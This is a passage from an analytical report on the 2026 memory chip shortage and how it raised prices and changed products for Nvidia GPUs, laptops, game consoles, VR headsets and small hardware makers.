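| RTX 5070 (12GB) | 128-bit | 4 × 24Gb | 12GB | 384GB/s | 4,608 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 192-bit | 6 × 16Gb | 12GB | 672GB/s | 5,888 |
| RTX 5090 | 256-bit | 8 × 24Gb | 24GB | 896GB/s | 10,496 |

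The last row shows that Nvidia had been using 24Gb chips in its most expensive laptop GPU since 2025. In April 2026, it put them in a mid-range one.

### When a larger version adds supply

If the total amount of memory were fixed, the 12GB version would make the shortage worse, because 2,400GB of memory is enough for 300 GPUs with 8GB each but only 200 with 12GB.

The 12GB version lets Nvidia sell more GPUs only if it uses memory chips that the 8GB version could not. Each version uses four chips. Suppose Nvidia has 1,200 of the 16Gb chips, enough for 300 GPUs with 8GB, and can also buy 400 of the 24Gb chips. Those are enough for another 100 GPUs with 12GB, so Nvidia can sell 400 GPUs instead of 300.

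The 8GB version can't easily use the larger 3GB chips. Three of them would provide 9GB but leave a quarter of the memory bus unused, cutting bandwidth to 288GB/s. Filling all four positions gives the GPU 12GB.

The claim that the 12GB version eased the shortage is an inference. Nvidia said in Burnes's post that its partners can use a second pool of memory, but it has not said how many 24Gb chips it can get or how many more laptops its partners can build with them.

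For a few months, 24Gb chips add to the memory supply, but over a year or more they compete with 16Gb chips for the same factory capacity. A 24Gb chip takes up more silicon than a 16Gb chip, so a memory maker that stopped producing the larger chips could make more of the smaller ones from the same number of wafers. It can't switch wafers that are already partly finished.

The 24Gb chips also seem expensive, which is odd for a supply that would otherwise go unused. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, reported a leak that put the price of a 24Gb GDDR7 chip at two to three times that of a 16Gb chip. The larger chip holds only 1.5 times as much, so each gigabyte costs between a third more and twice as much as on the smaller one. If the leak is right, 24Gb chips are scarcer than 16Gb chips relative to demand, and Nvidia is paying a premium for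 the extra units.

Tom's Hardware suggested that Nvidia may be keeping the costly memory chips for the few products with the highest margins. Laptop GPUs tend to earn higher margins than desktop ones, and a mid-range laptop GPU needs only four of the chips. Desktop cards with the same chips, the RTX 50 Super series, had been rumoured for 2026 but had not appeared, and Nvidia has not announced them.

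### Laptop prices since June 2026

XMG, a German gaming laptop brand, warned in April that the 12GB RTX 5070 would cost almost as much as the RTX 5070 Ti, Notebookcheck reported. At the same price, the 12GB RTX 5070 would be a poor purchase because the Ti has the same amount of memory, 28% more processing cores and 75% more bandwidth.

XMG expected the first laptops with the 12GB RTX 5070 to ship around June, and it began selling its own, the Apex 17, in July (XMG, 2026). Later that month, the 12GB version appeared in the specifications of two Lenovo models, the LOQ 17 and the ThinkBook 16p, as Lilly (2026) reported in *Lenovo LOQ 17 Gaming Laptop Levels Up With New 12GB RTX 5070*.

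Two pages on the German comparison site Notebookinfo, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Grafikkarte* and *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Ti Grafikkarte*, show June's cheapest laptops with the older GPUs. Notebookcheck's *XMG's Apex 16 Max with the GeForce RTX 5070 Ti* gives the early 2026 price of XMG's RTX 5070 Ti laptop.

| Laptop | GPU | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMG Apex 16 Max | RTX 5070 Ti, 12GB | Early 2026 | €2,100 |
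| Cheapest on Notebookinfo | RTX 5070, 8GB | June 2026 | €1,499 |
| Cheapest on Notebookinfo | RTX 5070 Ti, 12GB | June 2026 | €2,314 |
| XMG Apex 17 | RTX 5060, 8GB | July 2026 | €2,249 |
| XMG Apex 17 | RTX 5070, 12GB | July 2026 | €2,534 |

XMG's warning was, if anything, too mild for its own laptops. The Apex 17 with the 12GB RTX 5070 cost €220 more than the cheapest Ti laptop of the month before, and €434 more than XMG had charged for a Ti laptop a few months earlier. The comparison is inexact because the Apex 17 has a larger screen, and RAM and storage prices rose in the meantime. Even with the weaker RTX 5060, the Apex 17 cost nearly as much as the cheapest Ti laptop.

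The two Apex 17 models offer the fairest comparison because they differ only in their GPU. The 12GB RTX 5070 version costs €285 more than the RTX 5060 version and has 4GB more video memory and 38% more processing cores.

In September, XMG (2026) introduced the Apex 16 with the 12GB RTX 5070. It follows the 2025 Apex 16 Max, which had the RTX 5070 Ti. Both have 12GB of video memory, so a buyer who compares only that number won't notice that the newer laptop has 43% less memory bandwidth.

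In the US, Lenovo's Legion 7a with the 12GB version was listed at $3,375, though Tom's Hardware noted that it is a premium laptop and that Lenovo's Legion 7i offered the same GPU for less.

Framework sells graphics modules separately from its laptops, for owners to install themselves. It listed the 12GB module at $1,199 and the 8GB module at $699, according to TechSpot.

Memory alone probably doesn't explain the $500 difference. For the four 24Gb chips in the 12GB module to cost $500 more than four 16Gb chips, a 16Gb chip would have to cost $62.50 if the 24Gb chips were three times the price, or $125 if they were twice the price. An ordinary 16Gb DDR5 chip cost $48 in September, after several more months of price increases. GDDR7 is more expensive than DDR5, but both figures still look high for April.

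Framework said the price was beyond its control. It also warned that the 8GB module would cost more once its existing allocation of GDDR7 ran out, Tom's Hardware reported. Part of the $500 difference between the $699 8GB module and the $1,199 12GB module is therefore due to the 12GB module's memory being bought later, at higher prices.

### Where 8GB limits games

A game keeps the images that cover its surfaces (textures), the shapes of its objects and its lighting data in video memory. If these need more than 8GB, an 8GB GPU has to fetch the rest from the computer's RAM. That connection carries at most about 64GB a second in each direction, a sixth of the speed of the laptop RTX 5070's memory. The game may pause briefly or show blurred surfaces until the data arrives.

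*What are the benefits of 12 GB of VRAM*, published by XMG's partner shop bestware, lists the settings most likely to cause this: detailed textures, high resolutions, user-made modifications and ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through a scene. The explanation fits how the hardware works, but bestware sells these laptops and gives no measurements. A proper test would run the same games on both versions at the same power limit and record the slowest frames as well as the average, because a game can have a high average frame rate and still stutter every time it loads new textures.

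In games that need less than 8GB, the two versions should perform almost identically, because they have the same number of cores and the same bandwidth. The extra memory can make a bigger difference for AI programs. A language model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7GB at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves about 1GB free on the 8GB version and 5GB on the 12GB version. The program needs some of that space to store the conversation.

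### Desktop cards: the first price rise

Desktop cards have a list price, which Nvidia or AMD suggests at launch, and a street price, which shops charge. The technology site TechSpot tracks street prices in ten countries. For each card, it uses the lowest in-stock price, so many buyers pay more than its figures.

Graphics card prices were at their lowest in November 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). They then rose by about 15% on average in three months. Windows Report's *RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti Prices Surge* (2026) lists the increases for 14 cards.

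| Card | Video memory | Increase, November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32GB GDDR7 | 31.6% |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB GDDR7 | 25.0% |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16GB GDDR7 | 21.5% |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 8GB GDDR7 | 11.0% |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 16GB GDDR6 | 14.5% |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 8GB GDDR6 | 12.5% |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16GB GDDR6 | 7.5% |

The RTX 5060 Ti shows the effect of memory on price most clearly, because its 8GB and 16GB versions have the same GPU. Their list prices are about $380 and $430, so the extra 8GB originally cost $50. If both sold at list price in November, the increases in the table raised them to about $422 and $522, doubling the price of the extra 8GB to $100.

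Memory explains the price differences between brands less well. AMD's RX 9070 XT has as much video memory as the RTX 5070 Ti, but its price rose by less than a third as much. It uses GDDR6, an older type of memory that may have been easier to get. Demand for Nvidia's cards may also have been stronger.

TweakTown's *AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards will be more expensive in early 2026* reported a leak that AMD would raise its prices first, in January, followed by Nvidia in February, as their fixed-price memory contracts ended. But by February, prices for Nvidia's cards had generally risen more than those for AMD's. Shops can raise prices in anticipation of an increase, so retail prices are weak evidence of when either company began charging its partners more.

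### From a pause in spring to a 35% rise in autumn

Graphics card prices stopped rising in the spring. Wccftech's *Australia Buyers Pay Just 9.5% More For GPUs* (2026) found most cards in April still close to their February prices, and some in Australia up to 15% cheaper. The article attributed the pause to weaker demand. DRAM prices were still climbing steeply at the time, so card prices don't follow memory prices month by month.

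Prices rose again in the summer. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (2026) reported in July that GDDR6 and GDDR7 had become more expensive and that Chinese shops had begun to stockpile cards. By October, prices were 35% higher than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). If prices stayed level from February to July, the average card cost about 55% more in October than in November 2025 (1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55).

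The table compares US street prices with list prices. The figures for AMD's cards come from Digital Citizen's *GPU prices keep rising in 2026* (2026), and the RTX 5090 figure comes from its *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026).

| Card | List price | Lowest US price | Date | Above list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5050 | $250 | $420 | October 2026 | 68% |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, 16GB | $430 | about $730 | August 2026 | 70% |
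| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $3,899 | June 2026 | 95% |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, 8GB | $299 | $359 | August 2026 | 20% |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, 16GB | $349 | $459 | August 2026 | 32% |

Some of these prices are less typical than others. The RTX 5050 jumped from $310 to $420 in the US in a single month, but rose only a little in most other countries. Across all ten countries, it was 41% above list price. TechSpot records the lowest price, so one cheap shop selling out can cause a jump like this.

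The 16GB RTX 5060 Ti sold for an average of 53% above list price across the ten countries, making it the second most overpriced card after the RTX 5090, according to TechSpot (2026). In the US it cost almost as much as the list price of the much faster RTX 5070 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan* found that October prices in Japan were up to 41% higher than on Amazon in the US, with the RTX 5060 Ti showing the largest increase.

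In August, AMD's cards were much closer to their list prices than Nvidia's. TechSpot's October data showed AMD's prices rising faster than Nvidia's, although the RX 9070 cards had gone up less than the cheaper RX 9060 XT. There was still a large gap in value between the two brands.

AMD had also raised its official prices before Nvidia. On 4 November, Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, reported that Nvidia was expected to follow with increases of up to $500. The prediction came at least partly true in China, where Colorful raised its distributor price for the RTX 5080 by about $420 during November, more than 40% of the card's $999 US list price, and for the Chinese version of the RTX 5090 by nearly $500.

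Another, more extreme rumour that month put the RTX 5080 at $3,000 and the RTX 5070 Ti at $2,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up*. A $500 increase would take the RTX 5080's list price to about $1,500, so shops would have to double it to reach $3,000. They have charged that kind of markup on the RTX 5090, but the rumour is weak evidence that they would do the same with the RTX 5080, which is easier to find.

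### What Nvidia has said about supply

Nvidia has confirmed that supply was tight but has given no figures. In February 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote in the *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* that supply constraints would hold back gaming revenue in the next quarter "and beyond". Gaming revenue was up 47% from a year earlier but down 13% from the previous quarter. She attributed the drop to shops' stocks returning to normal after the holidays. Tom's Hardware reported that management said on the results call that it expected gaming supply to be "very tight" for a couple of quarters.

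By May Nvidia was also citing weaker demand. In a passage from its results for the quarter to April, quoted by Wccftech, it said high memory and system prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs. Both explanations can be true, because expensive memory limits how many cards Nvidia's partners can build and makes the rest of a gaming PC so expensive that fewer people want a new card.

### Leaks about cuts and missing models

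In the most important leak about late 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its board partners to expect 20–30% fewer gaming GPUs between November and January. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, traces the claim through the news site VideoCardz to Board Channels, a Chinese forum for distributors. The forum report names no models, and the cut may apply only to China. Nvidia has not confirmed the cut.

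Manufacturers have reportedly been steering Chinese distributors towards the RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, older cards that don't need GDDR7. RTX 5090 cards were hard to find, and Notebookcheck (2026) reported in November that many ready-built PCs with that card had gone out of stock. One US shop listed the card at more than $6,200, according to Faisal. A single listing can be a seller's guess, though, so comparing it with June's lowest price of $3,899 wouldn't give a reliable measure of the increase.

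The leaks about unreleased cards mostly concern 24Gb memory chips. The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus, so it takes eight chips. It now has 16GB using 16Gb chips, and would have 24GB using 24Gb chips. Nvidia made the same substitution in the RTX 5070 laptop GPU, but each card would need twice as many of the larger chips as the laptop GPU does.

In July, Morales reported that the RTX 50 Super cards were ready but Nvidia was holding them back because of the price of memory chips. In November, a leak described the probability that the RTX 5080 Super had been delayed as "extremely high", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed*. Notebookcheck reported the same month that Nvidia had abandoned a 24GB RTX 5080 planned for China in January 2027 and would keep selling the 16GB model there.

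Nvidia had not announced any of these cards, so it has not officially delayed or cancelled anything. The leaks agree on the cause, but they may not be independent, since several sites can publish stories that all come from the same one or two people in the Chinese supply chain. The firmest evidence is that no desktop RTX 50 Super card had gone on sale by early December.

### Nvidia's incentive to favour data centres

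Gaming used to be Nvidia's main business, but outsiders can no longer see how large it is. Since May 2026 Nvidia has reported it as part of a category called Edge Computing, which also includes workstations, game consoles, robots, cars and mobile network equipment. The *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* recalculate earlier quarters in the same way. The last row of the table comes from Nvidia's November results, and its Edge Computing figure is total revenue minus data-centre revenue.

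| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Edge Computing revenue | Edge Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2bn | $5.8bn | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | $62.3bn | $5.8bn | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $75.2bn | $6.4bn | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0bn | $7.2bn | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6bn | about $8.2bn | 7.1% |

Nvidia would lose little revenue by selling fewer gaming GPUs. If gaming GPUs bring in half of Edge Computing revenue, or $4.1 billion a quarter, selling 25% fewer at unchanged prices would reduce quarterly revenue by about $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's total. Data-centre revenue grew by more than $18 billion in the latest quarter.

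Data-centre products are also more profitable. S&P Global (2026) put Nvidia's gross margin on gaming at 58.5% in the quarter to July, compared with 75% for the whole company. Nvidia no longer reports gaming results separately, so the 58.5% is best treated as an estimate.

Despite this incentive, Nvidia can't freely move memory between its gaming and data-centre businesses, because its main data-centre GPUs use HBM and can't take the GDDR7 chips meant for gaming cards. Data centres affect the supply of gaming memory mostly through the memory makers, which decide how much of each type to produce. Nvidia must, however, divide its engineers and its orders with the chip manufacturer TSMC between the two businesses.

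Workstation cards compete more directly for GDDR7. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a card for engineers, film studios and AI developers, has 96GB of memory in 32 of the 24Gb chips. Its price had risen more than 50% to $13,250 by early 2026, according to Wccftech (2026). That is $138 per gigabyte, compared with $27 for the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti at its list price and about $46 at its August street price. Nvidia receives only part of these retail prices, but the difference is so large that a company short of GDDR7 would normally supply workstation cards first and cheap gaming cards with a lot of memory last.

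Nvidia's results are consistent with this. Revenue from Edge Computing, its business outside data centres, was 29% higher than a year earlier in the quarter to April. The company said strong workstation demand drove the growth, partly offset by weak consumer PC sales. Revenue was 27% higher in the next quarter, according to Nvidia, and about 42% higher in the quarter to October. The business is growing quickly even if gamers have fewer cards to choose from, but higher prices could account for some of that growth, so it doesn't show that Nvidia is shipping more GPUs.

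The shortage is starting to hurt Nvidia's margins too. The company expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). S&P Global reported that management had warned in August that memory costs would reduce margins. Memory may not account for the whole decline, because Nvidia is also introducing its Vera Rubin server racks, which have a different mix of component costs, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026).

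AMD still publishes its gaming revenue, but the figure combines Radeon graphics cards with its game console chips. A good quarter for console chips could hide a fall in card sales, so AMD's results don't show whether it gained customers from Nvidia while its cards were cheaper.

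## Game consoles and headsets: fixed designs and rising costs

The PlayStation 5 (PS5) and the Xbox Series consoles use GDDR6, the same type of memory as AMD's graphics cards. Nvidia could change the amount of memory in a laptop GPU, and phone makers could go back to 4GB, but a console maker has to keep the amount it chose at launch. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo therefore had fewer ways to respond to the shortage, and all three raised their prices between April and September 2026.

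### Why a console can't have less memory

Every standard PS5 has 16GB of memory, which its processor and graphics chip share. Developers write games to use nearly all of the available memory because they know every owner has at least that much. Players can turn down a PC game's settings on a weaker machine, but a PS5 with 12GB couldn't run many existing games unless their developers reworked them.

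Microsoft sells consoles with two amounts of memory, 10GB in the Series S and 16GB in the Series X. It launched both in 2020, and developers have had to plan for both ever since.

Storage is easier to change because it mostly affects how many games an owner can keep installed. Microsoft dropped its 2-terabyte Xbox when it raised prices in 2026. Otherwise, a console maker can charge more, earn less on each console, make fewer of them, or look for savings in other parts.

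### Selling hardware near cost

Console makers often sell hardware at about cost or at a loss, and make their money later from their own games, commissions on other companies' games, and subscriptions. The Miami Herald explains that this model relied on parts becoming cheaper over a console's life, which reduced the loss on each unit. In 2026 the cost of memory rose instead.

Suppose a company sells a console at cost for $500 and earns $60 a year from each owner's games and subscriptions. If memory adds $100 to the cost and the price stays the same, the company needs 20 months to earn that back. If the console is new and buyers will use it for six years, it is still worth selling, since each buyer brings in $360. If the next console is only 18 months away, each buyer brings in $90 and the company loses $10, unless the buyer also buys the successor.

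Sony is closer to the second case. According to VGChartz, it told investors in February that the PS5 was in its sixth year, that it had shipped 92 million units, and that it had already expected hardware sales to decline gradually. It said most of its sales would come from software and network services, "which will not be affected by memory prices". In August its chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, suggested that the timing of the shortage was lucky for the PS5, according to Push Square's *'We Don't Need to Aggressively Sell the Console'* (2026).

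Nintendo is closer to the first. It launched the Switch 2 in June 2025, just before memory prices rose sharply, and each buyer it loses now could have bought its games for years.

### Sony's Black Friday discount

In November 2025, when DRAM contract prices were already rising quickly, Sony cut the price of the PS5 by $100 for Black Friday, which took the standard model in the US from $549.99 to $449.99.

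The discount is weak evidence that Sony was absorbing higher memory costs, because the consoles in shops that month probably contained memory bought at lower prices. A console maker buys chips, assembles the consoles, ships them overseas and fills warehouses before the holidays. If this takes four months, a PS5 sold in late November contains memory bought in July. Memory bought in December at double the price would reach shops in April.

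Sony raised its prices in April, but it hasn't published enough about its inventory to show that this determined the timing. A buyer who had missed the Black Friday offer then had to pay $649.99, which was 44% more than the offer price and 18% more than the previous regular price.

### The price rises of 2026

The table shows regular US prices before tax. Sony's new prices come from VGC's *Confirmed*, which gives the wrong old price for the PS5 Pro. Fortune (2026) reported a $150 increase, so the old price was $749.99. The Xbox prices come from Windows Central, and the Switch 2 price comes from HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Hike Confirmed*.

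| Console | Date of change | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 | 2 April | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% |
| PS5 Digital Edition | 2 April | $499.99 | $599.99 | 20% |
| PS5 Pro | 2 April | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% |
| Xbox Series S, 512GB | 1 August | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% |
| Xbox Series S, 1TB | 1 August | $449.99 | $599.99 | 33% |
| Xbox Series X Digital, 1TB | 1 August | $599.99 | $749.99 | 25% |
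| Xbox Series X, 1TB | 1 August | $649.99 | $799.99 | 23% |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | 1 September | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% |

Sony also raised the price of the PlayStation Portal, a handheld screen for playing PS5 games remotely, from $199.99 to $249.99. In its announcement, Sony cited "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" and didn't mention memory. But in May, a Sony executive told reporters that higher memory prices raise the cost of building a console, according to Sony's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

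Microsoft was much more specific. It said that the prices it paid for storage and memory had risen to more than 2.5 times their earlier level and that it expected them to double again by autumn 2027, according to VGC's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150*. It announced its console price increases on 25 June, the same day Apple raised the prices of some MacBooks and iPads by up to 25%, according to Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026).

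A memo from the head of Xbox differs slightly from the June announcement on the timing of cost increases. According to the memo, as reported in The Shortcut's *Xbox Series X25 Limited Edition price could be higher than expected*, the price of console storage more than doubled between autumn 2025 and February 2026 and had "since doubled again", which would make it over four times the original price. Both accounts put costs at about five times their 2025 level by late 2027. But if the memo is right about storage, most of that increase has already happened, while according to the June announcement half of it was still to come. The memo may be later, and its figures cover only storage, although it says memory costs have followed a broadly similar path.

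Microsoft raised Xbox prices by $100 for 512GB models and $150 for 1TB models. The increases depended only on storage, so the 1TB Series S went up by as much as the Series X, which has 6GB more RAM. The 1TB Series S now costs $100 more than the 512GB version, up from $50.

Quartz reported that Microsoft offered a trade-in scheme, refurbished consoles for up to $100 less than new ones, and 12 months of interest-free credit through Amazon. Even with the full $100 discount, a refurbished 1TB Xbox costs $50 more than a new one did in July.

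Nintendo announced its price increase in May, which took effect in Japan on 25 May and in North America and Europe on 1 September. It blamed changes in market conditions that it expected to last "over the medium to long term", according to Thurrott's *Nintendo Announces Switch 2 Price Increases*. American buyers had more than three months to buy at the old price, whereas Sony had given its customers about a week. In June, Nintendo also offered American buyers a bundle that saved $29.99 on a console and a game.

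### Separating memory from tariffs and exchange rates

US tariffs (taxes on imported goods) had already made consoles more expensive in 2025. Windows Central says tariffs were largely responsible for that year's two Xbox price rises. Sony raised its US console prices in August 2025, citing "a challenging economic environment", according to PC Gamer's *Sony hikes the PS5 price by $100, PS5 Pro by $150*.

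Tariffs are much less likely to be the main cause of the 2026 increases. Sony also raised prices in Britain, the rest of Europe and Japan, where US import taxes don't apply. In November 2025, it expected tariffs to reduce its operating income by 50 billion yen in the year to March 2026. In July 2026, after a US court judgment against the tariffs, it told investors it expected refunds of about 80 billion yen in the year to March 2027. Those refunds were the main reason its game profit rose 37% in the quarter to June, just after it raised the price of the PS5.

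Exchange rates matter more in Japan. Companies generally buy memory in dollars, so a weaker yen raises the cost of memory for a company that sells its consoles in yen. The average price of a dollar rose 8%, from 147.4 yen in the third quarter of 2025 to 159.3 yen a year later, according to Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026).

| Switch 2 price | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
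| Japan | ¥49,980 | ¥59,980 | 20% |
| United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% |
| Canada | C$629.99 | C$679.99 | 8% |
| Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% |

At 159.3 yen to the dollar, the Switch 2's old Japanese price was about $314 and the new one about $377. So Nintendo had been earning far less per console in Japan than in the US, and the larger increase in Japan narrowed the gap. Nintendo didn't raise the price of the more expensive multilingual version it sells in its Japanese online store, according to MMOHuts' *Nintendo is raising Switch 2 prices*. Both versions contain the same memory, so memory alone can't explain why only the Japanese-language version went up.

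Nintendo has said that memory and other components, exchange rates, oil prices and US tariffs would together add about 100 billion yen to its costs, according to Creative Bloq's *The Switch 2 price hike*. Divided by the 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles that Nintendo expected to sell in the year to March 2027, this comes to about 6,100 yen, or $38, per console. Memory accounts for only part of that, and Nintendo hasn't said how much. Some of the cost also belongs to the original Switch, which Nintendo still sells.

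### What Sony told investors

Sony decided to protect its hardware margin and let sales depend on how much memory it could buy. In May, its finance chief, Lin Tao, said Sony would base its PS5 sales plan for the year to March 2027 on the memory it could get "at reasonable prices". She expected hardware to be about as profitable as in the previous year. To achieve that, Sony had to cover nearly all of the steep increase in memory costs through higher console prices, smaller discounts and savings on other parts.

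In February the company could get the minimum memory it needed for the 2026 holiday season, Automaton reported. By May it had secured enough for the rest of the calendar year and partly agreed on the price. By July it had enough for its planned sales through March 2027.

In November Sony said it had "aligned on the quantity" of memory it would need from its suppliers for the fiscal year ending in March 2028. As with HP's agreements, securing the quantity doesn't settle what Sony will pay. Barker (2026), in *Sony Has Secured Enough Memory to Meet Console Demand Through March 2028*, points out that Sony hasn't published its sales forecast for that year and may still have to change the PS5's price.

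Operating income at Sony's game division rose 83% to 220.1 billion yen in the quarter to September, even though PS5 sales fell, according to Takahashi (2026) in *Sony's game division profits rose 83% in September quarter*. Sony sold about 2.6 million PS5s in the quarter.

The 83% figure overstates the improvement. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp attributes the increase to network services and software, and to the absence of a write-down that Sony had made a year earlier on Bungie, one of its game studios. The division's revenue rose by 95.3 billion yen, of which 73.0 billion came from changes in exchange rates. Without those changes, revenue would have grown by 2%. Still, the results support Sony's argument that an established console can bring in money from existing owners when new hardware is expensive.

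### What Nintendo and Microsoft disclosed

Nintendo raised its US price by less than Sony and Microsoft and is absorbing more of the cost. It told investors in May that keeping the old price would have significantly hurt its profitability, according to The Shortcut's *Nintendo Switch 2 price increase explained, and multiple factors are to blame*. My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026) reported that the company said in November it had enough memory and no plans for another increase. But Nintendo warned that this could change if "we cannot absorb the costs through our own efforts", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*.

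Nintendo's forecast of 16.5 million Switch 2 sales is 17% below the 19.86 million it sold in the previous fiscal year. Barchart describes the 19.86 million as an earlier forecast rather than actual sales, which makes it look as if Nintendo cut its target because of the price rise.

Nintendo sold 2.67 million Switch 2 consoles in the quarter to September, 41% fewer than a year earlier, and its profit was lower than analysts expected, according to CriticalPixel's *Switch 2 Sales Drop 41% as Nintendo Holds Forecast* (2026). These results are weak evidence of how buyers reacted to the higher price, because the comparison is with the console's first full quarter on sale, when many of Nintendo's keenest customers bought one. The new price also applied only in September in North America and Europe, and some Americans may have bought in July or August to avoid it. The holiday quarter will be the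 first with the higher price in effect throughout in all these markets.

Microsoft doesn't publish its console sales, so we can't tell how many buyers it lost after August. Its statements to customers and employees about memory describe what it pays for parts but don't give its margin on the finished console. The price of the 1TB Series S rose by a third, more than that of any other console, so Microsoft seems to be passing on a large part of the cost. It may also have started with a thinner margin than Sony.

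### Valve's Steam Machine and Steam Deck

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, announced a small living-room PC called the Steam Machine in November 2025. Unlike Sony, it had to set a new product's price in the middle of the shortage.

Valve first planned to release the Steam Machine in early 2026. In February it moved the launch to the first half of the year and said it couldn't yet set a price because of memory and storage shortages. It also delayed a new controller and a virtual-reality headset, the Steam Frame, according to Engadget's *Valve delays Steam Machine thanks to storage and RAM shortages*. Valve later changed its wording to "this year", as Tom's Hardware's *Valve changes Steam Machine release date to this 'year'* reported. Reservations opened on 22 June.

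The Steam Machine costs $1,049 with 512GB of storage and $1,349 with 2TB, or $79 more with a controller, according to *Valve Blames Memory Shortage for Pricier Steam Machine*. Valve said its original price goal was "no longer viable" and that the new price reflected what it had paid for components over the previous six months. It never published the original goal, so the shortage's effect on the price is unknown. The 2TB model costs $300 more than the 512GB model, or about $200 per extra terabyte, the same rate Microsoft now charges on the Series S.

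At times Valve could not get some components "at all, at any price", according to its statement in Windows Central, so it made fewer machines for the launch. It used a lottery to decide who could buy one, partly to keep out resellers.

Valve has less reason than Sony to sell hardware cheaply. The Steam Machine is a PC, so buyers can use it for other things and get their games elsewhere. Many also already buy games from Steam on another computer. A subsidy might therefore bring Valve little extra income.

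The shortage also affected the Steam Deck, the handheld PC that Valve has sold since 2022. Valve warned in February that memory and storage shortages would leave the OLED version out of stock at times in some regions.

### Meta's Quest headsets

Like consoles, Meta's virtual-reality headsets come with a fixed amount of memory and a store from which the manufacturer earns commissions. Meta raised the headsets' US prices on 19 April 2026, according to Stewart (2026), *Meta Announces Price Increases For Quest 3 Headsets*.

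| Headset | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest 3S, 128GB | $299.99 | $349.99 | 17% |
| Quest 3S, 256GB | $399.99 | $449.99 | 13% |
| Quest 3, 512GB | $499.99 | $599.99 | 20% |

These increases are close to Sony's, but Meta named memory chips as the specific cause. It also raised prices for refurbished headsets but not for accessories, most of which need little or no memory.

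All three headsets have 8GB of LPDDR5, according to PC Gamer's *Meta is raising the price of the Quest 3 and Quest 3S*, so the extra cost of RAM should be about the same for each. Storage could explain why the price of the Quest 3 rose by twice as much as the others, but not why both Quest 3S models rose by $50, since one has twice the storage of the other. Meta may have wanted to keep its cheapest models affordable.

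Meta is also one of the companies whose open-ended orders for data-centre memory helped cause the shortage, so its headset business is competing for chips with its own AI business.

Meta has reversed such an increase before, after raising the price of the Quest 2 by $100 in 2022 because of production costs, according to Road to VR's *Meta is Raising Quest 3 and Quest 3S Prices*. A similar cut may take longer this time, since memory makers expect supply to stay tight through 2028.

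### The next generation of consoles

Sony has confirmed that it is working on a successor to the PS5 but hasn't announced a release date or price. In May it said it had decided neither and expected memory to remain very expensive in the year to March 2028. It was looking for savings on other parts and considering new ways of selling the hardware, including changes to its business model. In November it said development was on schedule, according to GamesRadar+'s *PS6 development is "progressing as scheduled," Sony assures*. Sony hasn't made that schedule public, so the console could still have been delayed from an earlier plan.

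Sony said its memory agreement, which runs to March 2028, covers its projected hardware sales. Those sales could all be PS5s, so the agreement doesn't show that a new console will launch before then, as some have speculated. Sony's higher spending on its next platform is better evidence that the project is going ahead. Its profit forecast for the current year includes this spending, and Sony said profit from its existing game business would otherwise grow by at least 10%.

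Microsoft has said it plans a handheld in 2027 and its next console in 2028, Barker reports. Prices of up to $1,800 for the Xbox and perhaps more than $1,000 for the next PlayStation are only rumours or guesses. The Steam Machine makes a four-figure price plausible, but Valve does not subsidise it with game sales, and memory prices could change a lot by 2028.

The shortage could affect the next consoles long after memory prices fall, because Sony and Microsoft have to choose an amount of memory that developers will work with for perhaps seven years. If they choose less because memory is expensive now, games will have to fit within that limit for all that time. If they choose more, they will have to charge a high price at launch or lose money on each console until memory becomes cheaper.

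## Small buyers: Raspberry Pi, Fairphone, Framework and home PC builders

Small companies rarely get the kind of supply agreement that Sony has. Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap single-board computers, Fairphone, which makes repairable phones, and the laptop maker Framework have all had to raise prices at least once because of the memory shortage. Framework also had to change what some customers had already ordered.

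### The terms small buyers get

Instrumental's *AI Demand Eats Memory Chip Supply* says long-term agreements favour large companies with predictable demand. It cites the memory analyst Jim Handy, who said suppliers put customers that have cancelled orders or paid late at the back of the queue. Small firms are more likely to have done both, because one failed product can leave them short of cash.

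A small maker without a supply agreement buys from distributors or on the spot market. By March 2026, some DRAM sellers were reportedly changing their prices by the hour, so a company that needed a week to approve a purchase couldn't rely on their quotes.

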